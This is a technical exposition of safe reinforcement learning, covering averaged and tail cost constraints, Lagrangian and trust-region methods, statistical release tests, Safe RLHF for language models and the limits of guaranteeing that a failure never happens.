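The expected values in the table average over starting states as well as over chance. Suppose the warehouse robot starts equally often from each of ten docks, and collides with probability 0.001 per trip from one dock and never from the other nine. The average is 0.0001, the same as for the long route, but the people who work near the one dangerous dock face ten times that risk. The designers could set a separate limit for each dock, provided they know in advance which groups of people need separate limits.

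Averaging over a language model's responses to different requests can hide unsafe ones. In some training methods, a scoring model gives each response a cost, which is positive if the response is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Very safe responses can then cancel out unsafe ones in the average, a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". In one of its experiments, the starting model's average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe.

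Costs that are never negative rule out this cancellation, but a low average still allows some failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which can make it less safe. The paper proves that even if the average damage is at most μ, any fraction of examples smaller than μ/τ can have damage above a threshold τ. If μ is 0.01 and τ is 0.1, almost 10% of the examples can exceed the threshold.

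They therefore limit the share of failures directly, which makes the constraint a probability over examples. In their experiments, up to 250 of the 5,000 safety examples (5%) could fail. This is clearly better than constraining an average when failures are what matter. But all 250 failures could involve the same kind of request, and a slight failure counts as much as a severe one.

Adding up costs over time also hides differences. A robot arm that presses on a patient with 1 newton for 100 seconds has the same total cost as one that presses with 100 newtons for one second. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sum with the highest cost in a run. But it constrains the expected peak, so a few runs can still have very high peaks if most have low ones.

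### Limits on the worst runs

Tail measures address this problem by describing only the worst outcomes. The value at risk at 10% is, roughly, the cost that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) trains agents under a limit on value at risk, which amounts to limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds a given amount. This does not limit how high the costs in the worst tenth of runs can be.

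Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst runs. If q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of runs do not exceed, then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

CVaR is never smaller than the value at risk, so a limit on CVaR implies the same limit on value at risk. At the 10% level, the random policy in the left/right example has a value at risk of 12 and a CVaR of about 17.6. For the policy that goes left five times, both are 5. A CVaR limit of 5 would rule out the random policy, which a limit of 5 on the expectation permits.

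Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at the 10% level, which is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, is 100. They then tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget and found CVaRs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

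These results are weaker evidence for the gap than they appear, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average, which an ordinary report of mean cost would have shown. The ninth had an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. *BCPPO* (2026) gives a better idea of how common the problem is. In its experiments, 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but had a CVaR above it, and most combinations of method and task produced no such policies.

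Stricter constraints did not always help. On one navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including adding the remaining budget to the agent's state, as in *Sauté RL*. As they tightened the constraints, the agents almost stopped doing the task, yet the CVaR stayed above about 130. But in simulated running tasks, several methods brought the tail within the budget without losing much reward, including an ordinary limit on average cost set below the real budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when enough runs are both safe and productive. If so, the environment may matter more than the choice of tail measure.

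Anyone reporting a CVaR figure also needs to say which distribution's tail it measures. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost of a single operating period once the system has settled down, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to the states and actions the agent visits. The worst tenth of states may all come from one disastrous run or be spread evenly over many ordinary ones.

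CVaR over whole runs is the closest of these to what people mean by a bad outcome, but it is harder to optimise. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that, unlike expected reward, it cannot be broken down step by step in the original MDP. The usual remedy is to add a variable to the state, much as the left/right agent needs its damage budget in its state.

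CVaR is still an average. If nine of the ten worst runs have zero loss and the tenth has a loss of 250, the CVaR is 25 and the policy meets Tetteh and Fleming's budget. Looking further into the tail requires more data, because a test of 100 runs will usually miss an event that happens once in 10,000. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the far tail from less extreme observations. This helps if very large losses follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. But a robot's gentle bumps into shelves may give little information about how it would bring one down.

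### Late harms and a walking robot

Discounting adds another difficulty because it gives later harms less weight. With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 100 counts 37% as much as the same harm at the start, and a harm at step 500 less than 1% as much. Discounting keeps sums finite when a run has no end. Paternain and colleagues point out that it can also be read as a random horizon, as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last. This makes sense for a mission that could end at any moment, but less sense for a robot that will certainly work an eight-hour shift, because a collision in the last hour injures people as badly as one in the first.

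A discounted limit can still give a guarantee up to a chosen step T. An unsafe step at or before T adds at least γ^T to the discounted count of unsafe visits, so keeping the expected count below εγ^T keeps the probability of an unsafe state by step T below ε. With γ = 0.99, T = 500 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.00007, and it guarantees nothing about later steps. Similarly, *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) states that its discounted limit conservatively approximates the joint chance constraint if γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

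In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) met these problems when they trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. They wanted to impose a joint chance constraint, such as keeping the squatting robot's base at least 0.4 metres above the ground throughout a ten-second episode with probability at least 0.9. Training directly on this constraint tended to stall, possibly because each episode gives only one yes-or-no result.

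They therefore used a cumulative cost instead. In an episode of n steps, an unsafe step has cost 1 − ε/n and a safe step has cost −ε/n, so the undiscounted total is the number of unsafe steps minus ε. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε, and the probability of ever being unsafe is also at most ε by the inequality proved above. In the experiments they also smoothed the cost to encourage the robots to stay away from the boundary of the safe set.

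But they trained with γ = 0.99 because it worked better, and this choice removes the guarantee. The humanoid takes 50 actions per second, so a 10-second episode has 500 steps. With ε = 0.1, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound limits the probability of a violation. Under the unsmoothed cost, a humanoid could drop below the height limit for one step, eight seconds into every episode, and still satisfy the discounted constraint. Mestres and colleagues give a correction that restores the guarantee, but it would divide the allowance ε by about 30 for the humanoid and 2,300 for the drone.

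The robots nevertheless behaved much better than these bounds suggest. In simulation, a substantially smaller share of episodes had at least one violation than under standard training without a safety constraint, and the real drone avoided obstacles while staying inside its arena. For squatting, a penalty in the reward function worked about as well once the researchers found the right weight, which varied from task to task. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions and that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The evidence that these robots are safe comes from counting violations, and the share of episodes with a violation estimates the joint probability that the researchers originally wanted to limit.

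## Guarantees from constrained optimisation and statistical tests

Two families of methods aim at safe policies using data alone, without a verified model of the environment. The first includes Lagrangian methods, which automate the search for a good penalty weight, such as the one the squatting humanoid needed. In the second, engineers train a policy however they like and test it statistically before release.

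### A price for violations

The theory of constrained MDPs goes back to operations research, and researchers usually cite Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost, and d the limit on cost. The problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d. There may be several costs with a limit each, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy feasible if it meets all of them. When the model is known and finite, linear programming finds the best feasible policy. A learning agent doesn't know the model, so most methods work with the Lagrangian instead:

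L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. At a fixed price, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Training alternates two updates. The learner improves the policy at the current price, then changes the price to

max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

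Suppose this converges to a policy π* and a multiplier λ* ≥ 0 such that π* maximises L at λ*, π* stays within the limit, and either π* reaches the limit exactly or λ* = 0. Then π* is the best feasible policy. For any feasible π, the bracket in L is zero or negative, so J_r(π) ≤ L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) = J_r(π*).

That argument covers only the end point. The warehouse robot, whose two routes tie at a penalty of about 293 per collision, shows what can happen on the way. Suppose the limit is 0.001 collisions per trip, α is 1,000, the penalty starts at zero, and training finds the best route for each penalty. The robot first takes the short route, which exceeds the limit by 0.009, so each update raises the penalty by 9. The penalty passes 293 after 33 updates, and until then the robot collides at ten times the permitted rate. It then switches to the long route, and the penalty falls by 0.9 per update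 until it drops below 293 and the robot switches back. From then on, one policy in every eleven takes the short route. The average collision probability over all eleven is exactly 0.001, but none of them has that probability, and engineers who stop training at an arbitrary moment may ship the short-route policy, which collides at ten times the permitted rate.

A neural policy changes gradually, so its costs swing rather than jump, but the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) still reacts only to violations that have already happened. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the weight reacts too slowly, the policy can violate its constraints. One remedy is to adjust the weight with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports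 that PID methods still oscillate, and that a more elaborate controller reduced violations by up to 74%, though it makes the swings smaller without limiting their size.

### The trust-region step and its bound

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted a guarantee for every policy along the way. Their algorithm, CPO, faces a basic difficulty: it must choose a new policy using trajectories from the old one. It therefore estimates the new policy's cost as

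J_c(π_old) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states s come from the old policy and the actions a from the new one. A_c is the cost advantage, the amount by which an action raises expected future cost compared with the old policy's usual behaviour. The estimate ignores the fact that the new policy will also visit different states. This matters little if the policies are similar, so CPO looks for the highest reward only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here those over actions.) Within that region, the estimated cost must not exceed d.

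Achiam and colleagues proved that the true cost of the new policy then satisfies

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With a discount γ of 0.99 and a step size δ of 0.01, the margin above the limit is about 1,400 ε. If ε is 0.1, which requires only one state where the new policy changes expected future cost by that much, the margin is 140. When each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so even the worst possible policy would satisfy the bound. Even with a limit of zero, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Reducing the margin to 1 with ε at 0.1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

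Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a strict guarantee would take steps too small to be useful, and offer CPO as a practical approximation. The implementation uses linear approximations of the objective and the constraint, estimated from samples. Tangri and Calliess point out that the bound does not account for the resulting estimation error. The bound also does not apply when no policy in the trust region meets the limit, in which case CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. The table of algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' survey has a dash for CPO under both "optimality" and "safety" guarantees.

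CPO nevertheless did well in the original experiments, in which simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples among bombs. It kept the average cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or overcorrected. One four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met its constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Fixed penalties did even worse. On the same task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

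### Measured violations

Later benchmark results are more mixed. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested their own method and ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with the cost limit set to zero. These are some of their results for a simple robot that must reach goals among hazards. PPO and TRPO are two common learning algorithms, here with a Lagrangian multiplier added.

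| Method | Mean cost per episode | Episodes without a violation | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42 | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 79% | 0.11 |
| CPO | 9.3 | 86% | −1.5 |
| SB-TRPO | 18 | 68% | 2.4 |

No method came close to zero cost. CPO was the safest of these four, but it violated the constraint in one episode out of seven and did the task so badly that its reward was negative. A limit of zero is especially difficult for Lagrangian methods because cost can never fall below it, so the Lagrange multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely for a long time, and if it climbs too high, it cannot come back down.

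These methods do better with a looser limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) allowed an average cost of 25 per episode on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian kept within the limit in 23 of the 24 combinations, the best record of any method, but earned the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. A fixed penalty kept within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest, so adjusting the penalty clearly helped. However, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that three other constrained methods exceeded the same limit on a simulated racing track in every run at the middle level, with mean costs from 45 to 133. Two of the three had met the limit in most of the *CRAX* combinations.

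Which of the two approaches performs better also depends on the benchmark. CPO stayed within its limits better than a Lagrangian method in the 2017 experiments, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports the opposite for Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. An engineer with a new task therefore cannot tell from the algorithm alone whether the policy will meet its limit, and has to measure it.

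### Testing a candidate before release

The second family turns that measurement into a guarantee. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues described a class of algorithms that they call Seldonian. The user chooses a function g, which is positive when a policy is unsafe, and a tolerance δ (unrelated to CPO's step size). The algorithm must then satisfy

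P(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the random data set and alg(D) the policy that the algorithm returns. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, the usual design has three steps. It splits the data in two, trains a candidate policy on one part, and uses the other to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

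Under Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent samples lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean exceeds the sample mean by no more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.039. If the robot's limit is 0.05 collisions per trip, its sample mean must be at most about 0.011, so a candidate passes if it has 11 collisions or fewer in 1,000 test trips. The short route has a true rate of 0.01, a fifth of the limit, but would still fail about three times in ten. With a limit of 0.001, even a perfect record over 1,000 trips would fail. Passing with a perfect record would take about 1.5 million trips using Hoeffding's inequality, though tests designed for rare events need far fewer.

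The split matters because a search over many policies favours those that look safe by luck. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 0.64. The same thing happens when an engineer gets "No Solution Found" and keeps retraining and testing on the same held-out data until a policy passes.

Even with a proper test, the 5% limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. Suppose training is so poor that 99 in 100 candidates are unsafe. If an unsafe candidate passes with probability 0.05 and a safe one with probability 0.7, then 88% of the policies that pass are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because the algorithm returns an unsafe policy less than 5% of the time and usually returns nothing.

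At its optimum, a Lagrangian method earns the highest reward possible while keeping the expected cost within the limit, but it provides no probability that a particular training run has reached that optimum. A Seldonian algorithm bounds the probability of returning a policy that exceeds the limit, even with finitely many samples and however badly the training went. It doesn't guarantee any level of reward, so an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the definition. Engineers can combine the two by training a candidate policy with a Lagrangian method and testing it afterwards.

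### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Running an untested robot for 1,000 trips exposes people to the very risk that the test is meant to control. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's cost from logs of an old one. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Seldonian algorithms grew out of work by Thomas and colleagues in 2015 that put confidence bounds on such improvements. The basic technique, importance sampling, multiplies the cost of each logged trajectory by a weight, the product over all its steps of

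π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often get more weight. Suppose the old policy chose its route by tossing a fair coin and the new one takes the long route nine times in ten. Long-route trips then have weight 1.8 and short-route trips 0.2. The weighted collision rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00109, which is the new policy's true rate.

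With many decisions per trip, the weights become too large to be useful. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 logged actions, that trajectory has a weight of 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The Hoeffding margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so 1,000 trips would give a margin of more than 500 on a cost that lies between 0 and 1. CPO avoids multiplying these ratios by changing the policy only slightly and ignoring the change in the states it visits, so its estimate needs a correction term.

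The logs must also cover what the new policy will do. If the old policy always took the short route and the new one always takes the long route, every weight is zero, so the estimated cost is also zero. The new policy then looks perfectly safe even though nobody has tried it. Recent methods relax other requirements. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) estimates the old policy's action probabilities, and *PERRY* (2025) adds synthetic data to the real logs, but these methods must then account for errors in the estimates or the synthetic data.

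These guarantees no longer hold if the environment changes after the test. Suppose a robot collides on 1% of trips by day and 20% by night, and all the test trips took place by day. Given enough trips, it will probably pass a test with a limit of 5%. If half its later trips are at night, its collision rate will be 10.5%. More daytime tests would only make the estimate of the daytime rate more precise. The 95% confidence covers sampling error under the tested conditions and does not account for the chance that those conditions will change.

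### Language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness and trains a reward model r and a cost model c. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the objective as

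maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is a prompt, y the model's response, and π_ref the model before this training. The KL term, weighted by β, discourages large departures from π_ref. Safe RLHF sets τ to zero and solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier.

This is a constrained MDP with a single step, so it guarantees only that, at the optimum, the learned cost model's average score for responses to prompts like those in training is at most zero. It doesn't bound the probability that a finished model misses this target, or the score of any single response. Oscillation is also a problem here, because developers release the model produced by the last update. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies both updates to damp the oscillations, so that the final model converges and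 not only the average over training.

Safe RLHF appears to reduce harmful output. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), its responses beat the starting model's on harmlessness in 76.5% of comparisons, against 60.7% for a model trained on reward alone. The average costs were −2.97 and −0.57, respectively. Both are below the limit of zero, so meeting the limit would not have distinguished the model trained with a safety constraint from the one trained without it.

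Chittepu and colleagues add a Seldonian test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model against a pessimistic version of the cost constraint, which makes it more likely to pass the test, and then scores its responses to held-out prompts. The test does not need off-policy evaluation, because a language model can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm does not return a model whose expected cost exceeds the threshold. The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent samples from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use, and that the average score is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. For costs with known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption.

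"Cost" in this theorem still means the cost model's score, and HC-RLHF's statistics cannot correct a weakness in how that score is learned. The cost model learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, using the difference in their scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave its training objective unchanged, but could make a language model that passes the test fail it. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so nothing in the training objective makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

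In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful for 29. None of 30 runs of the whole procedure with δ = 0.1 produced an unsafe model. If the failure rate were really 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that the training worked and give little evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

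To limit rare, severe failures too, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. It trains the model so that its responses exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference model's do. This controls the tail as well as the mean, but only relative to the reference model, which may itself be unsafe.

The assumption about prompts is the hardest to defend for a public chatbot, because users choose the prompts and some of them look for weaknesses. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of −3 on ordinary requests and +5 on attempts to trick it into helping with a crime. If 1% of the test prompts are such attempts, the average is −2.92, which is below the limit of zero, so the model passes. It would pass with any share of attempts below 37.5%, but an attacker who sends only such prompts would get responses with an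 average cost of +5.

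## What finite experience can establish about "never"

Statistical tests put a limit on an average or a rate. With enough collision-free trips, engineers can show that a robot probably collides on fewer than one trip in a thousand. But people who ask for safety often want a guarantee that the robot will never hit anyone, which no amount of data alone can support.

### Small risks over long horizons

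On the long route, the warehouse robot has a collision risk of 0.0001 per trip. Its chance of at least one collision is therefore about 9.5% over 1,000 independent trips, 63% over 10,000 and 86% over 20,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 20,000 trips, the engineers would have to reduce the risk per trip to about one in two million.

Any constant risk above zero eventually leads to a collision, so a guarantee of "never" with no time limit requires the risk to fall to zero, or towards zero fast enough that the total risk stays small. The study of invariant sets addresses whether a system can stay where the risk is exactly zero. A learner has the more basic problem of telling zero risk from almost zero risk.

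Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on a single toss and 0 if it has none, and a thousand tails in a row are compatible with both values.

### Two environments that look the same

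*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) formalizes this problem and proves a theorem about it. LTL is linear temporal logic, which includes the operators "Always" and "Eventually". A PAC guarantee for an LTL objective means here that, for every MDP, ε and δ, N samples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the objective is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

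The theorem is that such an algorithm exists if and only if the objective is finitary, meaning that there is some number H such that the first H steps of any trajectory settle whether it satisfies the objective. "No collision in the first 480 steps" is finitary, but "never a collision" is not, because a trajectory with no collision up to any given step may still contain one later.

The proof uses a pair of MDPs, which in their simplest form have three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g, where it has two actions, and it can never leave h or q once it gets there. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h and action 2 leads to q, each with a small probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second MDP swaps the two actions. If the objective is "never reach q", the best policy always takes action 1 in the first MDP and action 2 in the second, and each policy succeeds with probability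 1 in its own MDP.

No policy does well in both MDPs. Whatever the agent does, it leaves g with probability p at each step, so it eventually leaves with probability 1. If it takes action 1 on the step when it leaves, it ends up in h in the first MDP and in q in the second, and the reverse holds for action 2. The policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, so for any ε below one half, it can be within ε of optimal in at most one of them.

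Suppose the learner has never seen the agent leave g. Its data are then equally likely in both MDPs, so in at least one of them it picks a good policy with probability at most one half. The chance of seeing a departure in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, this is about 1%, so in one of the two MDPs the learner fails at least 49% of the time. In general, the failure probability in the worse MDP is at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping it below δ requires

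N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 2.3 million samples. The number grows without limit as p approaches zero, even if ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions stay the same, so no fixed N is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of MDPs for every LTL objective that is not finitary. The result holds even for a learner that can try any action in any state any number of times, which a robot in a warehouse cannot do. Because the bound is on samples, a faster computer would not reduce the number needed.

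The same example shows why finitary objectives don't have this problem. If the objective is to avoid q for 480 steps, the wrong action has only about a 0.0005 probability of failing when p is 10⁻⁶. A transition too rare for the learner to notice is also too rare to matter much over a short horizon, but over an unlimited horizon it determines whether the objective is met.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a parallel result at about the same time, that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the whole class of safety specifications. Their proof gives one safety specification that no algorithm can learn with a PAC guarantee, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each non-finitary objective separately. Alur and colleagues also show that a tiny error in an estimated model can make a policy planned with it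 unsafe. In one of their MDPs, a certain action keeps the agent safe forever with probability 1. If the estimate puts two transition probabilities at 1 − δ instead of 1, the best policy for the estimated model is safe with probability 0 in the true one, however small δ is. Discounted rewards do not have this problem, because a small enough error in the model reduces the reward only slightly.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms on the three-state example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. Each combination eventually learned a good policy, but needed more and more samples as p fell. An engineer who does not know p cannot tell from these results when to stop training.

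### What a guarantee costs

The simplest way round the theorem is to guarantee safety only up to a horizon H. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of samples from an existing algorithm. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the length of the formula, it is

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a robot with three states, two actions, a shift of 480 one-minute steps and an ε of 0.001, this comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ steps, or three billion years. It is a worst-case bound, and a problem this small would normally need far less. But doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by between 8 and 16, and the guarantee says nothing about step H + 1.

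Another option is to assume that no possible transition has a probability below some known value, p_min. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, show how this helps. Suppose the learner has tried an action n times in some state and wants to know whether it has seen every possible result. Any result it has missed has a probability of at least p_min, so the chance of missing it n times in a row is at most (1 − p_min)^n. This is at most δ if

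n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min).

If p_min is one third and δ is 0.1, six tries are enough. If p_min is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 0.05, the learner needs about three million tries for a single action in a single state. With 1,000 state-action pairs, it must also divide δ among them, and the total rises to about ten billion tries.

With this assumption, Ashok and colleagues could sometimes solve a problem that is otherwise impossible. They ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems to find the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal. Given only p_min, a general limit on how rare any possible event can be, the algorithm narrowed the answer to within 0.1 on six problems and did not narrow it at all on five. When it was also given the number of possible results for each action, it got within 0.1 on all 16.

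Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption, since chemists, for example, typically know bounds on reaction rates. It is a strong assumption for a warehouse, where nobody knows the smallest probability with which a person steps out from behind a shelf, and a value low enough to be credible makes the required number of tries enormous. Kueffner and colleagues note that for some systems it is easier to list the possible transitions than to say how rare they are. They write that without either kind of knowledge, PAC guarantees for reaching a goal over an infinite horizon are impossible in general. Newer work still needs such knowledge. For games between two agents, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) assumes that the learner knows which transitions are possible and can reach every relevant state and action with some minimum probability.

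Engineers who cannot justify a p_min can instead estimate or bound the total probability of the transitions they have not seen. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives an example with 10,000 samples, in which 12 transitions appeared exactly once. A standard estimate of the unseen probability is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. The guaranteed bound is much higher, placing the total below 0.1 with 95% confidence. This bound does not rule out a dangerous transition with a probability of 5%.

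Discounting avoids the theorem by changing the objective. In the three-state example with p = 10⁻⁶, the agent that always takes the wrong action reaches q with probability 1. But if γ is 0.99, the discounted value of that failure is only about 0.0001, because the failure usually comes very late. A learner with an ε of 0.001 can therefore return the wrong action and still satisfy its PAC guarantee. A γ closer to 1 would help, but how close it must be again depends on the unknown environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains that most algorithms also become less stable as γ approaches 1. It proposes maximising average reward over an unlimited run instead. That does not help with "never", because the method covers only specifications that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, whereas a single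 collision violates "never a collision".

The last option is to give up knowing when the learner has finished. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the policy most likely to reach a goal. Any LTL objective can be reduced to this problem. The algorithm works in stages, and at stage k it sets its guess for p_min, the permitted error ε and the permitted failure probability δ all to 1/2^k. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min, which happens at stage 20 if the true value is 10⁻⁶. From then on, each stage yields a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

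Two steps complete the proof. First, a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a gap between the best value among them and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any of these policies within ε of the best must be optimal. Second, the failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

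This is stronger than ordinary convergence, in which the policies' values approach the optimum but may never reach it. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm found optimal policies quickly. But the decisive stage depends on the true p_min and on the gap between policies, and Palasamudram and colleagues use that stage only in the proof. An engineer who stops at stage 12 cannot know whether that was too early. For a robot that must be deployed by a fixed date, this kind of guarantee supports the choice of learning algorithm but gives no assurance about the policy.

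### Testing for rare failures

Engineers can also ignore the model and count failures. Suppose a robot completes n independent trips without a collision. If its true collision rate per trip were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is at most about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. This is Ashok and colleagues' sample size formula, solved for the failure rate instead of the sample size.

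To show a collision rate of at most 0.001, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without a collision, compared with the 1.5 million trips that Hoeffding's inequality requires. To show 0.0001, it needs 30,000. If it collides once, the upper limit on its rate after n trips rises to about 4.7/n, and the test must continue to 47,000 trips. A robot must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true rate of 0.0001 completes 30,000 trips without a collision only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.00001 does so 74% of the time.

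For the most demanding targets, the numbers become absurd.

| Target | Failure-free experience for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One collision in 10,000 trips | 30,000 trips | 46,000 trips |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 420 million miles |
| One catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

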